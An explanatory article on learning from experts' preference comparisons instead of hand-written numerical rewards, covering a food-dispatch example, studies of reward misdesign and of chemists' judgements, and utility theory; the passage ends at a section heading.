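# Learning from Experts' Preferences Instead of Numerical Rewards or Costs

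## What is a preference query, and what does it replace?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices between options. A *preference query* is a request for a person, often an expert in the task, to pick the best of two or more options or rank them, without giving any numbers. Researchers have used these queries to train robots, plan simulated cancer treatments and decide which charity should get a load of surplus food. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call the two-option version a standard tool for learning how people want decision rules to work.

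A preference query usually replaces a number that somebody would otherwise have to write down. Most automated planning uses a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step, and the system maximises the total. A *cost function* is the same rule with the sign reversed, so the system minimises the total. A route planner that minimises minutes on the road has a cost function. A chess program that earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss has a reward function. The rules of chess more or less determine those numbers, which is true of few other tasks.

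A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations and actions such as one whole drive, or one course of treatment with a new dose every month. If the steps of a trajectory earn rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The higher the average total of the trajectories a policy produces, the better the policy. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions and shifts its policy towards the ones that lead to higher totals. In the standard version, people specify what counts as a good result only through the reward function.

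### Three ways to state a goal

In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag list three ways an expert can help a system learn a policy. The expert can write a reward function, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that maximises it. The expert can carry out the task and record it as a *demonstration*, which the system either copies directly or uses to infer a reward function that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning). Or the system can produce two trajectories of its own and ask the expert to pick the better one. They call this last option the least demanding because each answer takes only a few bits of information, though the expert may have to answer a great many questions.

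Writing a reward function, demonstrating a task and stating a preference require different skills. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to construct one. Demonstrating the task is also difficult if the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. But a person who can neither write the formula nor demonstrate the task may still recognise a well-scrambled egg.

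In the simplest preference query, the *pairwise comparison*, the expert picks one of two options. In a *top-choice query*, the expert picks the best of three or more options without ranking the others. The options may be single actions, situations, short stretches of behaviour or complete trajectories. In most work on robots and games, the learner generates the options and the expert only judges them, whereas a demonstration has to come from the expert.

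A preference query spares the expert from writing numerical rewards or costs, but the system may still use numbers. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts existing algorithms by what they learn from the expert's answers. Some adjust the policy directly, while others learn to predict which of two options the expert would prefer. A third group estimates a numerical function that represents the expert's criterion, which ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise as if someone had written it by hand.

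### The dispatcher

For example, a dispatcher at a food charity might take a call from a shop with surplus bread. Several organisations could use it, and a volunteer will drive it to one of them. The organisations differ in how many minutes away they are and how many weeks have passed since their last delivery. The dispatcher wants to spare the volunteers long drives and also wants nobody to wait too long, and on many days these aims favour different recipients.

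Suppose the dispatcher's judgement follows this rule:

score = v × weeks − minutes

Here v is the number of minutes of driving that one more week of waiting is worth. If v is 6, the dispatcher would accept up to six extra minutes of driving to reach a recipient who has waited one week longer. The score is in minutes, and the best recipient has the highest score. Reversing the sign turns the formula into a cost function. The choice of v matters a good deal, as three invented recipients show.

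| Recipient | Minutes of driving | Weeks since last delivery | Score if v = 3 | Score if v = 6 | Score if v = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food pantry | 10 | 1 | **−7** | −4 | −1 |
| Shelter | 25 | 4 | −13 | **−1** | 11 |
| After-school programme | 42 | 6 | −24 | −6 | **12** |

The bread goes to a different recipient under each value of v, so a programmer who wanted to automate the job would need to know v and would naturally ask the dispatcher. But the dispatcher doesn't know it, because people who allocate food don't think in minutes per week of waiting. The dispatcher can, however, quickly choose between the pantry and the shelter when shown both side by side, because the job consists of making such choices. Once the system has a good estimate of v, its policy is to send each donation to the recipient with the highest score.

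The example simplifies a real case. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that matches surplus food with organisations that can use it and posts each delivery on an app for volunteers. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to handle more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and distribute the food more fairly. However, fairer distribution meant longer drives, because donors tend to be in wealthier areas, where nearby recipients need the food less.

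Lee and colleagues used eight factors, compared with the invented dispatcher's two, including travel time, weeks since the last donation, the number of clients and the local poverty rate. They fitted a separate weight for each factor and each participant. The participants, who were staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations, each answered 40 to 50 randomly generated pairwise comparisons in a one-hour session. In another session they took the first route and assigned points to each factor themselves. Fifteen people completed the whole process and then chose between their two models without knowing which was which. Ten picked the model trained on their comparisons as closer to what they believed. The group was small, and for many of them the comparison model was also the more recent, so they may have preferred it only because it reflected their latest thinking.

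### Preferences, utilities and two kinds of information

Economists and computer scientists describe the dispatcher's judgements with a *preference relation*, written a ≽ b, which means "a is at least as good as b". If a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not, the dispatcher strictly prefers a. If both hold, the dispatcher considers the two options equally good. The relation is *complete* if a ≽ b or b ≽ a holds for every pair of options, so the dispatcher always has a verdict, even if it is a tie. It is *transitive* if a ≽ b and b ≽ c imply a ≽ c. A dispatcher who ranks the after-school programme above the shelter, and the shelter above the pantry, must then rank the programme above the pantry.

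Both properties are quite strong assumptions about the expert. Wirth and colleagues note that algorithms often also assume that the expert strictly prefers one option in every pair and never errs.

A *utility* is a number assigned to each option so that better options get higher numbers; formally, u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a ≽ b. For a finite list of options and a complete, transitive relation, such numbers always exist, and they can be worked out from comparisons without anyone supplying a number. One way is to count, for each option, how many options on the list it is at least as good as, including itself. For a dispatcher whose v is 9, the after-school programme gets a 3, the shelter a 2 and the pantry a 1.

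But only the order of these numbers matters, so 500, 2 and 1 would represent the same preferences as 3, 2 and 1. Numbers used this way give *ordinal* information, which is limited to which option is better. *Cardinal* information also includes how much better it is. The scores in the last column of the table are 12, 11 and −1, and if the rule is right, the gaps between them are meaningful. The programme and the shelter are nearly tied, while the pantry trails the shelter by the equivalent of 12 minutes' driving. Even if we added 100 to every score or converted minutes to seconds, the second gap would still be twelve times the first.

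The distinction matters because reward functions are cardinal and a single preference query yields an ordinal answer. Suppose two donations arrive on the same afternoon, and one plan serves the after-school programme and the pantry while another serves two shelters like the one in the table. Ranking the recipients doesn't determine which plan is better, because the first plan includes both the best recipient and the worst. If it makes sense to add the scores, the second plan is better, with a total of 22 (11 + 11) against 11 (12 − 1). Any system that sums rewards along a trajectory adds scores in this way at every step.

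### A short history

The idea of deriving a scale from choices is almost a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone started from the observation that the same person, comparing the same two handwriting samples on different days, will not always pick the same one. Thurstone treated this inconsistency as data. If 90% of judges say that crime A is worse than crime B, and only 55% say that B is worse than C, then A and B lie further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C do. Thurstone tried this out in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* by giving 266 students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. The students had to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even if they had to guess.

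In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula, still widely used, that turns the difference between two options' utilities into the probability that a person chooses one of them. For decades most of its applications were unrelated to machines that act. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports competitions as the most notable applications.

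Robotics supplied a different reason to ask for comparisons. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) aimed to train swarm robots, which are large groups of small and possibly unreliable machines, without a simulator. The expert knows what the swarm as a whole should achieve, but usually not what any single robot should do to achieve it. The paper likens this to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony gets its work done. The expert can hardly demonstrate the task either, since she cannot take the place of a swarm robot, but she can tell a more suitable behaviour from a less suitable one.

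In each round of their method, the robot tries a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the system updates its estimate of what she values and uses that estimate to find the next policy. Because human patience is limited, Akrour and colleagues aimed for between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. They tested the method on a robot that had to reach a target in a maze and on a pair of robots that had to move in step. A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose each new policy to make the expert's verdict on it as useful as possible. It learned a competent policy from a couple of dozen rankings in two test problems, one of them a simulated cancer treatment.

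A parallel effort, also from 2012, had the broader aim of letting reinforcement learning use qualitative feedback without first turning it into numbers. Chess annotators, for example, mark moves as excellent, dubious or blunders. These marks have an order but no agreed numerical value. The system learned from comparisons between trajectories to rank the actions available in each situation. It did not require every two trajectories to be comparable.

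These early experiments were small. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks, testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip. Unlike Thurstone's students, they could also call a pair equal or say they couldn't compare it. Answers took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with human judges required between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

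The judges in those experiments were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They had no relevant expertise and did not need any to judge a backflip. AI developers have since applied the same approach to language models, with people comparing two written answers instead of two clips. The judge's expertise can matter a great deal in those comparisons.

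## Why ask experts to compare options instead of giving numbers?

Comparisons are a slow way to find out what an expert wants, since each answer gives little information. The same expert might write a reward function in an afternoon, or score every option from 1 to 10. Asking for comparisons only makes sense if those numbers would be worse in some way, and researchers have given four reasons to expect that: some of the numbers have no right value, people often write reward functions incorrectly, experts misjudge their own criteria, and scores may shift with experts' moods or with what they have just seen.

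### Numbers with no right value

In 2009, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose monthly chemotherapy doses for simulated cancer patients. A higher dose shrank the tumour but was more toxic, and both a large tumour and high toxicity raised the risk of death. The reward function had to combine tumour size, toxicity and death into one number, which meant choosing four thresholds and eight scores. Zhao and colleagues noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results. A patient's death scored −60, which Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) call a rather arbitrary number in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*. They argue that people will always be able to dispute a reward function of this kind in medicine.

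The value assigned to death determines how much risk the system accepts. Suppose a strong dose earns 6 points (an invented number) if the patient survives it, while a weak dose earns 0 and carries no risk. If death is worth −60 and p is the chance that the strong dose kills the patient, its average reward is 6(1 − p) − 60p, so the system prefers the strong dose as long as p is below about 9%. With death at −600, it would accept a risk of only about 1%. A doctor may well have a view on which of these risks is acceptable, but is unlikely to express it as −60.

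Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the twelve numbers with an ordering of complete treatments. A treatment that the patient survives is better than one that the patient doesn't. If the patient survives both, the better treatment has both a lower peak toxicity and a smaller final tumour. The rule doesn't rank the treatments if one has the lower toxicity and the other the smaller tumour, or if the patient dies under both. A program applied this rule to simulated treatments. It ran ten pairs of treatments for every two doses, and preferred a dose whose treatments were better significantly more often. On 200 new simulated patients, the resulting policy had a lower death rate than any of four fixed doses or doses picked at random.

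The experiment shows that a learner can manage without the twelve numbers, but it doesn't show that the ordering leads to better treatment, because Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test their policy against one trained on the −60 reward. They also didn't ask any doctors, because the program worked out every preference from the rule. Counting wins gives a dose the same credit for winning a comparison because the patient survives as for winning because the tumour is slightly smaller and toxicity slightly lower. This still sets a trade-off between survival and smaller benefits, as the −60 did explicitly, but without anyone having chosen it. To learn how much risk a doctor would accept, a system would have to ask the doctor to choose between options that include risks, such as a treatment with a likely cure but a 5% chance of death and a safer treatment that does less.

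Drug discovery has a similar problem, because there is no agreed way to trade off how strongly a molecule binds to its target against how toxic or soluble it is. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which chemists see the properties of two molecules and pick the more promising one. The system estimates the trade-offs from their choices. It examined 6% of a library of 100,000 molecules and found up to 16 of the 37 known drugs for one target and 37 of the 58 for another, which was better than a search guided by binding strength alone. Part of the gain may come from considering more properties, which a chemist could also do by writing down a weight for each.

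### Rewards that people write by hand

Arbitrary reward functions do harm when they favour bad behaviour. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and could calculate the total reward for nine of the reward functions. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

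This check is a pairwise comparison with an obvious answer. Knox and colleagues point out that people find it hard to score whole drives consistently but can sometimes easily judge which of two drives is better.

Knox and colleagues also worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function ranked driving below staying parked. For example, if a reward function gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, five successful drives cancel one crash, so a car that maximises this reward will keep driving as long as it crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Even the strictest of the nine published functions would have favoured driving with a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Only one of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter.

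One possible argument for lenient penalties is that if the penalty for a crash is too large, a car may correctly learn, early in training, that it should never move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a light penalty and raise it as the driving improves, as long as the final reward function contains the penalty the designer wants.

The people who designed those reward functions had a difficult problem. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave a much simpler one to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random, cannot eat while thirsty, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The participants had to choose the reward for a step in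 each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

More than half of the participants (53%) chose numbers that failed for at least some positions of the food and water. Most of them (83%) had given each state a number to match how good they thought it was. One participant gave 1 to a creature that was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to one that was only hungry, −0.35 to one that was only thirsty and −1 to one that was both. The best strategy under this reward function is to stand by the water and drink forever.

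When food and water are nine steps apart, the creature can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns 10 points. It then loses 9 points walking to the water and earns 2.7 walking back, if it doesn't get thirsty again on the way. That comes to roughly 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, which is less than the 0.3 per step it earns by standing next to the water.

Asking this participant to compare single states would not have helped, because the participant thought that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. Comparing two complete runs, one spent drinking and one spent eating, would probably have exposed the mistake at once. So the benefit of comparisons depends on what people compare. If each option covers too little of the task, the expert has to guess how it will affect the rest, and this participant guessed wrong.

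In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. In a separate study, Booth and colleagues found a further problem with this method. People adjust the numbers until their own algorithm performs well, and the result may not work with another algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had earlier abandoned one that did much better with some standard algorithm. Almost all participants also added rewards for intermediate steps, such as drinking, although every available algorithm could have learned from the goal alone.

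None of these participants answered preference queries, so the study shows that writing rewards is difficult without showing that comparisons would have gone better. Two later studies come closer by giving people who write or choose reward functions some comparisons to check them against. Both use a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. If there are no ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

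where P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function put in the same order and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. For example, take the driving rewards of 10, 0 and −50 again, and add a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble is worth 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The other five pairs agree, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

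Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, returned to the world of food and water. They showed 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 runs, supposedly by an expert, and asked which of two reward functions matched it better. Practitioners who saw only the reward functions and the ranking picked the one that trained a better agent 65% of the time, compared with 93% when they also saw the coefficient. But the ranking came from the task's own performance measure, not a person, so the coefficient pointed almost directly to the right answer.

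In the newer study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a person did make the comparisons. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of landing videos from a simulated moon lander. The researchers asked 11 practitioners, who watched 15 of those pairs, to set eight weights for the lander. Five practitioners could see the total that their weights gave each video, and the other six could also see the coefficient. Landers trained with the first group's weights reached the pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for the second group's. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and the standard error of each figure was close to 20 percentage points.

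Even the practitioners who saw the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average, which led Muslimani and colleagues to develop a way to learn the reward function directly from the comparisons. Both groups knew which video the expert had preferred in each pair, and both could see whether their own weights agreed with those preferences. The six who saw the coefficient only had that agreement summed up in one number, which was apparently enough to make a large difference.

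### Experts misjudge their own criteria

The participants in these studies knew how reinforcement learning works but had no special knowledge of the task. Someone like the food dispatcher has the opposite background. Before choosing a weight for each factor, the dispatcher has to know which factors matter to the decision, and experts can be wrong about this.

Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 chemists to sort through about 4,000 fragments (small molecules that chemists build up into drugs), in eight batches of 500, and select the ones they would be willing to develop. Kutchukian and colleagues then fitted two kinds of statistical model to each chemist's selections, using 14 types of property such as size, polarity and the arrangement of rings. The chemists also reported which properties they had considered.

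The chemists reported 8.1 properties on average, but the models needed only about two to predict their selections. The properties that the chemists named had no systematic relation to the ones that the models used. One chemist's selections depended on size more than on anything else, and this chemist was more likely to select larger fragments. The same chemist listed several important properties, but not size.

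Kutchukian and colleagues used artificial selections to test whether their models were too crude to detect the other six properties, and found that the method could correctly identify at least four criteria. A single property in the models can also stand for complicated reasoning. One chemist generally rejected molecules with a certain kind of ring but accepted them if they also contained an acid group, and the models counted this as one property. And a criterion that rarely decides a case does little to improve a prediction. The chemists may therefore have considered eight properties, as they reported, even though one or two settled nearly every decision.

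Even on this more charitable reading, a reward function based on the chemists' reports would have predicted their decisions poorly, because it would have included about six properties that hardly mattered and, in one case, left out the most important one. A model fitted to their selections avoids both mistakes. Something similar may explain why most participants in *WeBuildAI* preferred the model trained on their comparisons to the one they had written themselves.

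The chemists, however, judged each fragment on its own instead of comparing fragments, and they set very different standards. The strictest chemist accepted 7% of the fragments and the most lenient 97%. Those who said they selected only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, and those who said they excluded only the worst accepted 61%. Two chemists could therefore have ranked all the fragments identically and still disagreed on about half of them. At least three in four chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, mostly ones they rejected.

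### Do scores drift?

Numerical scores have the same weakness as these accept-or-reject decisions. Suppose that the score an expert gives an option is u + b, where u is how good the expert thinks it is and b is how generous the expert feels. If b varies between people or between days, a 7 from one person may mean the same as a 5 from another. In a comparison, the expert judges both options at the same moment, so b is the same for both and cancels out:

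(u₁ + b) − (u₂ + b) = u₁ − u₂

Psychologists call one source of such variation *anchoring*. People who are unsure of a number start from some reference value and adjust it, usually not far enough. A dispatcher might score a 25-minute drive generously just after sending a volunteer on a 50-minute one, and more harshly after a morning of short trips.

Researchers at the drug company Novartis chose comparisons partly to avoid anchoring. For *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023), they collected more than 5,000 answers from 35 chemists over several months. Each question showed two molecules, and the chemist picked the one to follow up in an early search for drugs. The researchers kept the question vague on purpose to get quick answers based on intuition.

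They began with two trial rounds, in which 9 and then 14 chemists judged the same 200 pairs, along with 20 repeated pairs. To measure agreement they used *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Between chemists, kappa was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If two chemists would agree on half of the pairs by chance, these values correspond to agreement on 70% and 66% of pairs. When chemists judged the same pair again, the kappa between their earlier and later answers was about 0.6. So they were more consistent with themselves than with each other, but they sometimes changed their answers. They did not favour the molecule on either side of the screen.

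After the first round, some chemists complained about having to choose between two molecules that both had obvious problems. Choung and colleagues removed molecules with known problems before the second round. This may also have removed some easy pairs of one good molecule and one bad one, which would help explain why agreement fell.

In the main study, each pair went to a single chemist. Choung and colleagues trained a neural network to give every molecule a score, so that the difference between two scores predicted which molecule a chemist would choose. They measured its success by the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Given one pair in which the chemist chose the left molecule and another in which the chemist chose the right, the AUROC is the probability that the left molecule's score minus the right's is larger in the first pair than in the second. Guessing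 would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. The network reached 0.60 after 1,000 answers and more than 0.74 after 5,000, and it was still improving when the data ran out. The chemists disagreed so often that it could hardly have come close to 1.

The scores correlated only weakly with the standard measures that chemists calculate by computer. No correlation was much above 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and the strongest was with a common formula for drug-likeness. Choung and colleagues conclude that the network had learned something the standard measures don't capture. Random answers would also produce weak correlations, but the network could not have learned from them to predict choices it had never seen.

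The study therefore shows that comparisons can reveal a shared, learnable part of the chemists' judgement. It doesn't show that scores would have done worse, because no chemist in the study gave any. Choung and colleagues base that claim on earlier research, in which chemists who rated molecules one at a time often agreed poorly. Choung and colleagues attribute this partly to anchoring. But the earlier results vary a good deal. Kutchukian and colleagues mention one study in which chemists agreed closely on how easy molecules were to make, with squared correlations between 0.73 and 0.84. In another study, the range for drug-likeness was 0.40 to 0.56. How well experts agree seems to depend on the question as well as the format.

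*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) provides more direct evidence on drift. In the study, 94 crowd workers rated pairs of chatbot answers, which they either read or heard. They moved a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which recorded a number between 1 and 100 that was hidden from them to avoid anchoring. Each person rated the answers in 20 conversations, and the ratings did not drift over that time. However, people rated the second answer in each pair slightly higher than the first.

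The bigger problem was disagreement between raters. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. For a single rater it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. Averaging helps, and if one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

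Averaging the ratings of nine people raises reliability from 0.24 to 0.74, but a food charity can't ask nine dispatchers about every donation. The crowd workers who judged chatbots may have disagreed because their tastes differ, though, and a session of 20 conversations is short compared with the thousands of judgements a learner may need from one expert.

### When scores work better

A score also contains information that a comparison leaves out. If an expert has to choose between two terrible options, the learner finds out which is less terrible but not that both are unacceptable. The Novartis chemists ran into this problem. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) argues for ratings partly for this reason. With ratings, a person grades each trajectory, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The paper adds that a comparison requires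 the person to watch two trajectories instead of one.

Grades can also be converted into comparisons. If someone sorts 100 trajectories evenly into five grades, this gives 4,000 pairs of trajectories with different grades, and in each pair the preferred one is known. The pairs are not independent pieces of evidence, but collecting them one by one would take far longer than giving 100 grades.

Kharyal and colleagues propose a method that uses only the order of the grades. It takes one trajectory from each grade, predicts their total rewards and ranks them by these predictions. It then adjusts the predictions to reduce the average squared difference between rank and grade. For example, if three trajectories have grades 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The calculation doesn't require the step from "bad" to "neutral" to be as large as the step from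 "neutral" to "good".

Kharyal and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks against three methods that learn from comparisons and one older method that learns from ratings. Each method received the same number of ratings or comparisons. The new method reached a higher final performance than all the others on four tasks and learned faster than all of them on three. However, a program generated both the ratings and the comparisons from the true reward function, so the ratings were perfectly consistent. The tests therefore didn't address the main argument for comparisons, which is that human ratings are inconsistent.

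In a further experiment, eight people rated trajectories from two robot tasks. They used 4 to 12 grades and often graded trajectories with similar true rewards differently, but the new method still learned better from their ratings than the older rating method did. The participants reported little mental effort, about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Kharyal and colleagues did not ask anyone to make comparisons, so this experiment cannot show which format is easier. They cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less demanding than comparing and did better at the task, which goes against the usual assumption that comparisons are easier.

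A simple calculation shows how much more accurate comparisons have to be. Suppose an expert looks at two options of nearly equal value. If the expert scores both, let s be the typical error in the difference between the scores. If the expert compares them directly, let c be the typical error in the difference that the expert perceives. When the errors follow a bell curve and c is known, n pairs of scores estimate the true gap with a variance of s²/n, and n comparisons estimate it with a variance of about (π/2)c²/n. The comparisons are therefore more accurate if

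c < √(2/π) × s ≈ 0.8s

Comparing the options directly has to reduce the expert's error by at least a fifth to make up for the lost information about how far apart they are. If the learner only needs to know which option is better, any reduction is enough. When the options are far apart, the expert will choose the same one every time, so further comparisons reveal almost nothing about the gap.

Whether the error falls by a fifth depends on its source. If many people each score a few options, or one person scores them over several months, differences in how generously they score increase s but not c, which favours comparisons. If one expert scores everything in a single session, their generosity stays roughly the same and cancels out when the learner subtracts one score from another, much as it does in a comparison. This makes scores attractive, especially if each option takes a long time to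 examine, as with a video of a whole drive. Scores are also better when the scale has a fixed meaning, such as minutes of delay or the cost of a repair, and when the task requires deciding whether an option is good enough to use at all.

### Skill and bias

Comparisons and numerical scores both pass on an expert's prejudices along with the expert's skill. A chemist might favour larger fragments out of habit or after long experience with smaller ones that failed, and the choices would look the same either way. Choung and colleagues suspect that their chemists often fell back on personal experience when neither molecule was clearly better. A dispatcher who favours recipients who always answer the phone will probably also favour them when asked to compare options, and a learner that accurately predicts the dispatcher's choices will send those recipients more food. Scores have the same problem.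 Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated longer chatbot answers higher, whether they read them or heard them.

To tell an expert's skill from bias, one needs evidence that doesn't come from the expert. Choung and colleagues checked whether their network gave better scores to approved drugs than to molecules that a computer had generated by combining atoms in every permissible way. The network separated the two groups clearly, and the usual formula for drug-likeness did not. But the approved drugs were much larger than the generated molecules. When they left out the larger molecules, the usual formula worked well in part of the remaining range, so size may account for a good deal of the network's advantage. Choung and colleagues have not yet reported how the scores perform in a drug project with a specific target, where laboratory measurements could show whether the chemists' intuition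 was right.

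## Which forms of expert judgement can a single number represent?

The Novartis network gave every molecule one score, and the dispatcher's formula gives every recipient one. Both rely on the assumption that a single number can represent the expert's judgement. Whether it can depends partly on what the number is for. Ranking outcomes that are certain is easiest. It is harder to find a number whose average also ranks gambles correctly, and harder still to build that number by adding up rewards for single steps, as reinforcement learning does.

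### Plain rankings

A plain ranking is a complete and transitive preference relation, such as an editor's ordering of submitted manuscripts. For a finite list, counting how many options each one matches or beats gives a utility. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, shows that an infinite list also has a utility if its options can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first option gets 0. Each later option gets a higher number than any already used if it is better than all earlier options, and a lower one if it is worse than all of them. If it ties with an earlier option, it gets the same number, and if it falls between two, it gets a fraction between their numbers. Such a fraction always exists because the two numbers are different.

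Without transitivity there is no utility. Suppose that three dispatchers rank recipients a, b and c. One ranks them a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. By two votes to one, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same pattern to show why no single reward fits some pooled preferences. Whatever the utilities are,

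[u(a) − u(b)] + [u(b) − u(c)] + [u(c) − u(a)] = 0

but the majority's preferences require all three brackets to be positive. A utility exists for each dispatcher separately, so the trouble comes entirely from pooling their answers.

Ties can also cause problems if they are taken to mean equal utility. Fishburn gives the example of someone who prefers coffee without sugar to coffee with 1,000 grains, but is indifferent between no sugar and one grain, between one grain and two, and so on. Equal utility at each step would make all these cups equally good. A single number still works if a preference requires a minimum gap, so that the person prefers x to y only when u(x) > u(y) + 1. For a finite list, such a utility exists if the preferences meet two consistency conditions. One is that when the person strictly ranks three options, no fourth option ties with all three.

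An expert who finds two options incomparable has no complete ranking. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) represents such an expert with several utilities instead of one.

### Steady trade-offs

Most experts weigh several criteria. An *additive utility* scores each criterion separately and adds the scores:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

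In the simplest version, each score is a fixed weight times the amount, as in the dispatcher's formula. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes professionals using utilities with several criteria for decisions such as where to build airports and power plants and how to treat patients.

An additive utility requires the criteria to be independent. If two airport sites are equally noisy, the planner's choice between them on cost and safety must not depend on how noisy they both are. The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1960 that an additive utility exists if this holds for every group of criteria, at least three criteria matter, and the ranking has no sudden jumps. With only two criteria, the ranking must satisfy a further condition.

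Besides additivity, fixed weights require the dispatcher's v to be the same for a recipient's second week of waiting as for the eighth. A dispatcher who would add 3 minutes of driving to spare someone a second week, but 15 minutes to spare them an eighth, has no single v. That dispatcher's score can still be a sum, f(weeks) − minutes, where f rises more steeply as the wait gets longer.

### Attitudes to risk

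These utilities rank outcomes that are certain, but treatments fail and volunteers cancel. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when a utility can also rank gambles by their average. The expert's preferences over gambles must satisfy four axioms. Completeness and transitivity work as they do in a plain ranking, while independence and continuity are about chance:

- Independence requires the ranking of A and B to stay the same when the expert has only some chance of getting the chosen one and would otherwise get C.
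- Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with two coin flips that both give chocolate on tails. One gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer the first flip.

If all four axioms hold, there is a utility whose average ranks every gamble correctly. This utility is cardinal, since only its zero point and its unit are arbitrary. Suppose a surgeon thinks leaving a patient's condition untreated is exactly as good as an operation with a 95% chance of a cure and a 5% chance of death. If death has utility 0 and a cure has utility 1, leaving the condition untreated has utility 0.95. Unlike the −60 in the chemotherapy study, this number follows from a risk the surgeon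 considers acceptable.

A single utility can also represent caution. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble pays more on average. A utility equal to the square root of the money gives the same ranking, since the certain sum scores about 949 and the gamble averages about 707.

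Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from their behaviour in pursuing them. That is true, but a learner that sees only the expert's choices cannot easily tell the two apart.

### Strict priorities

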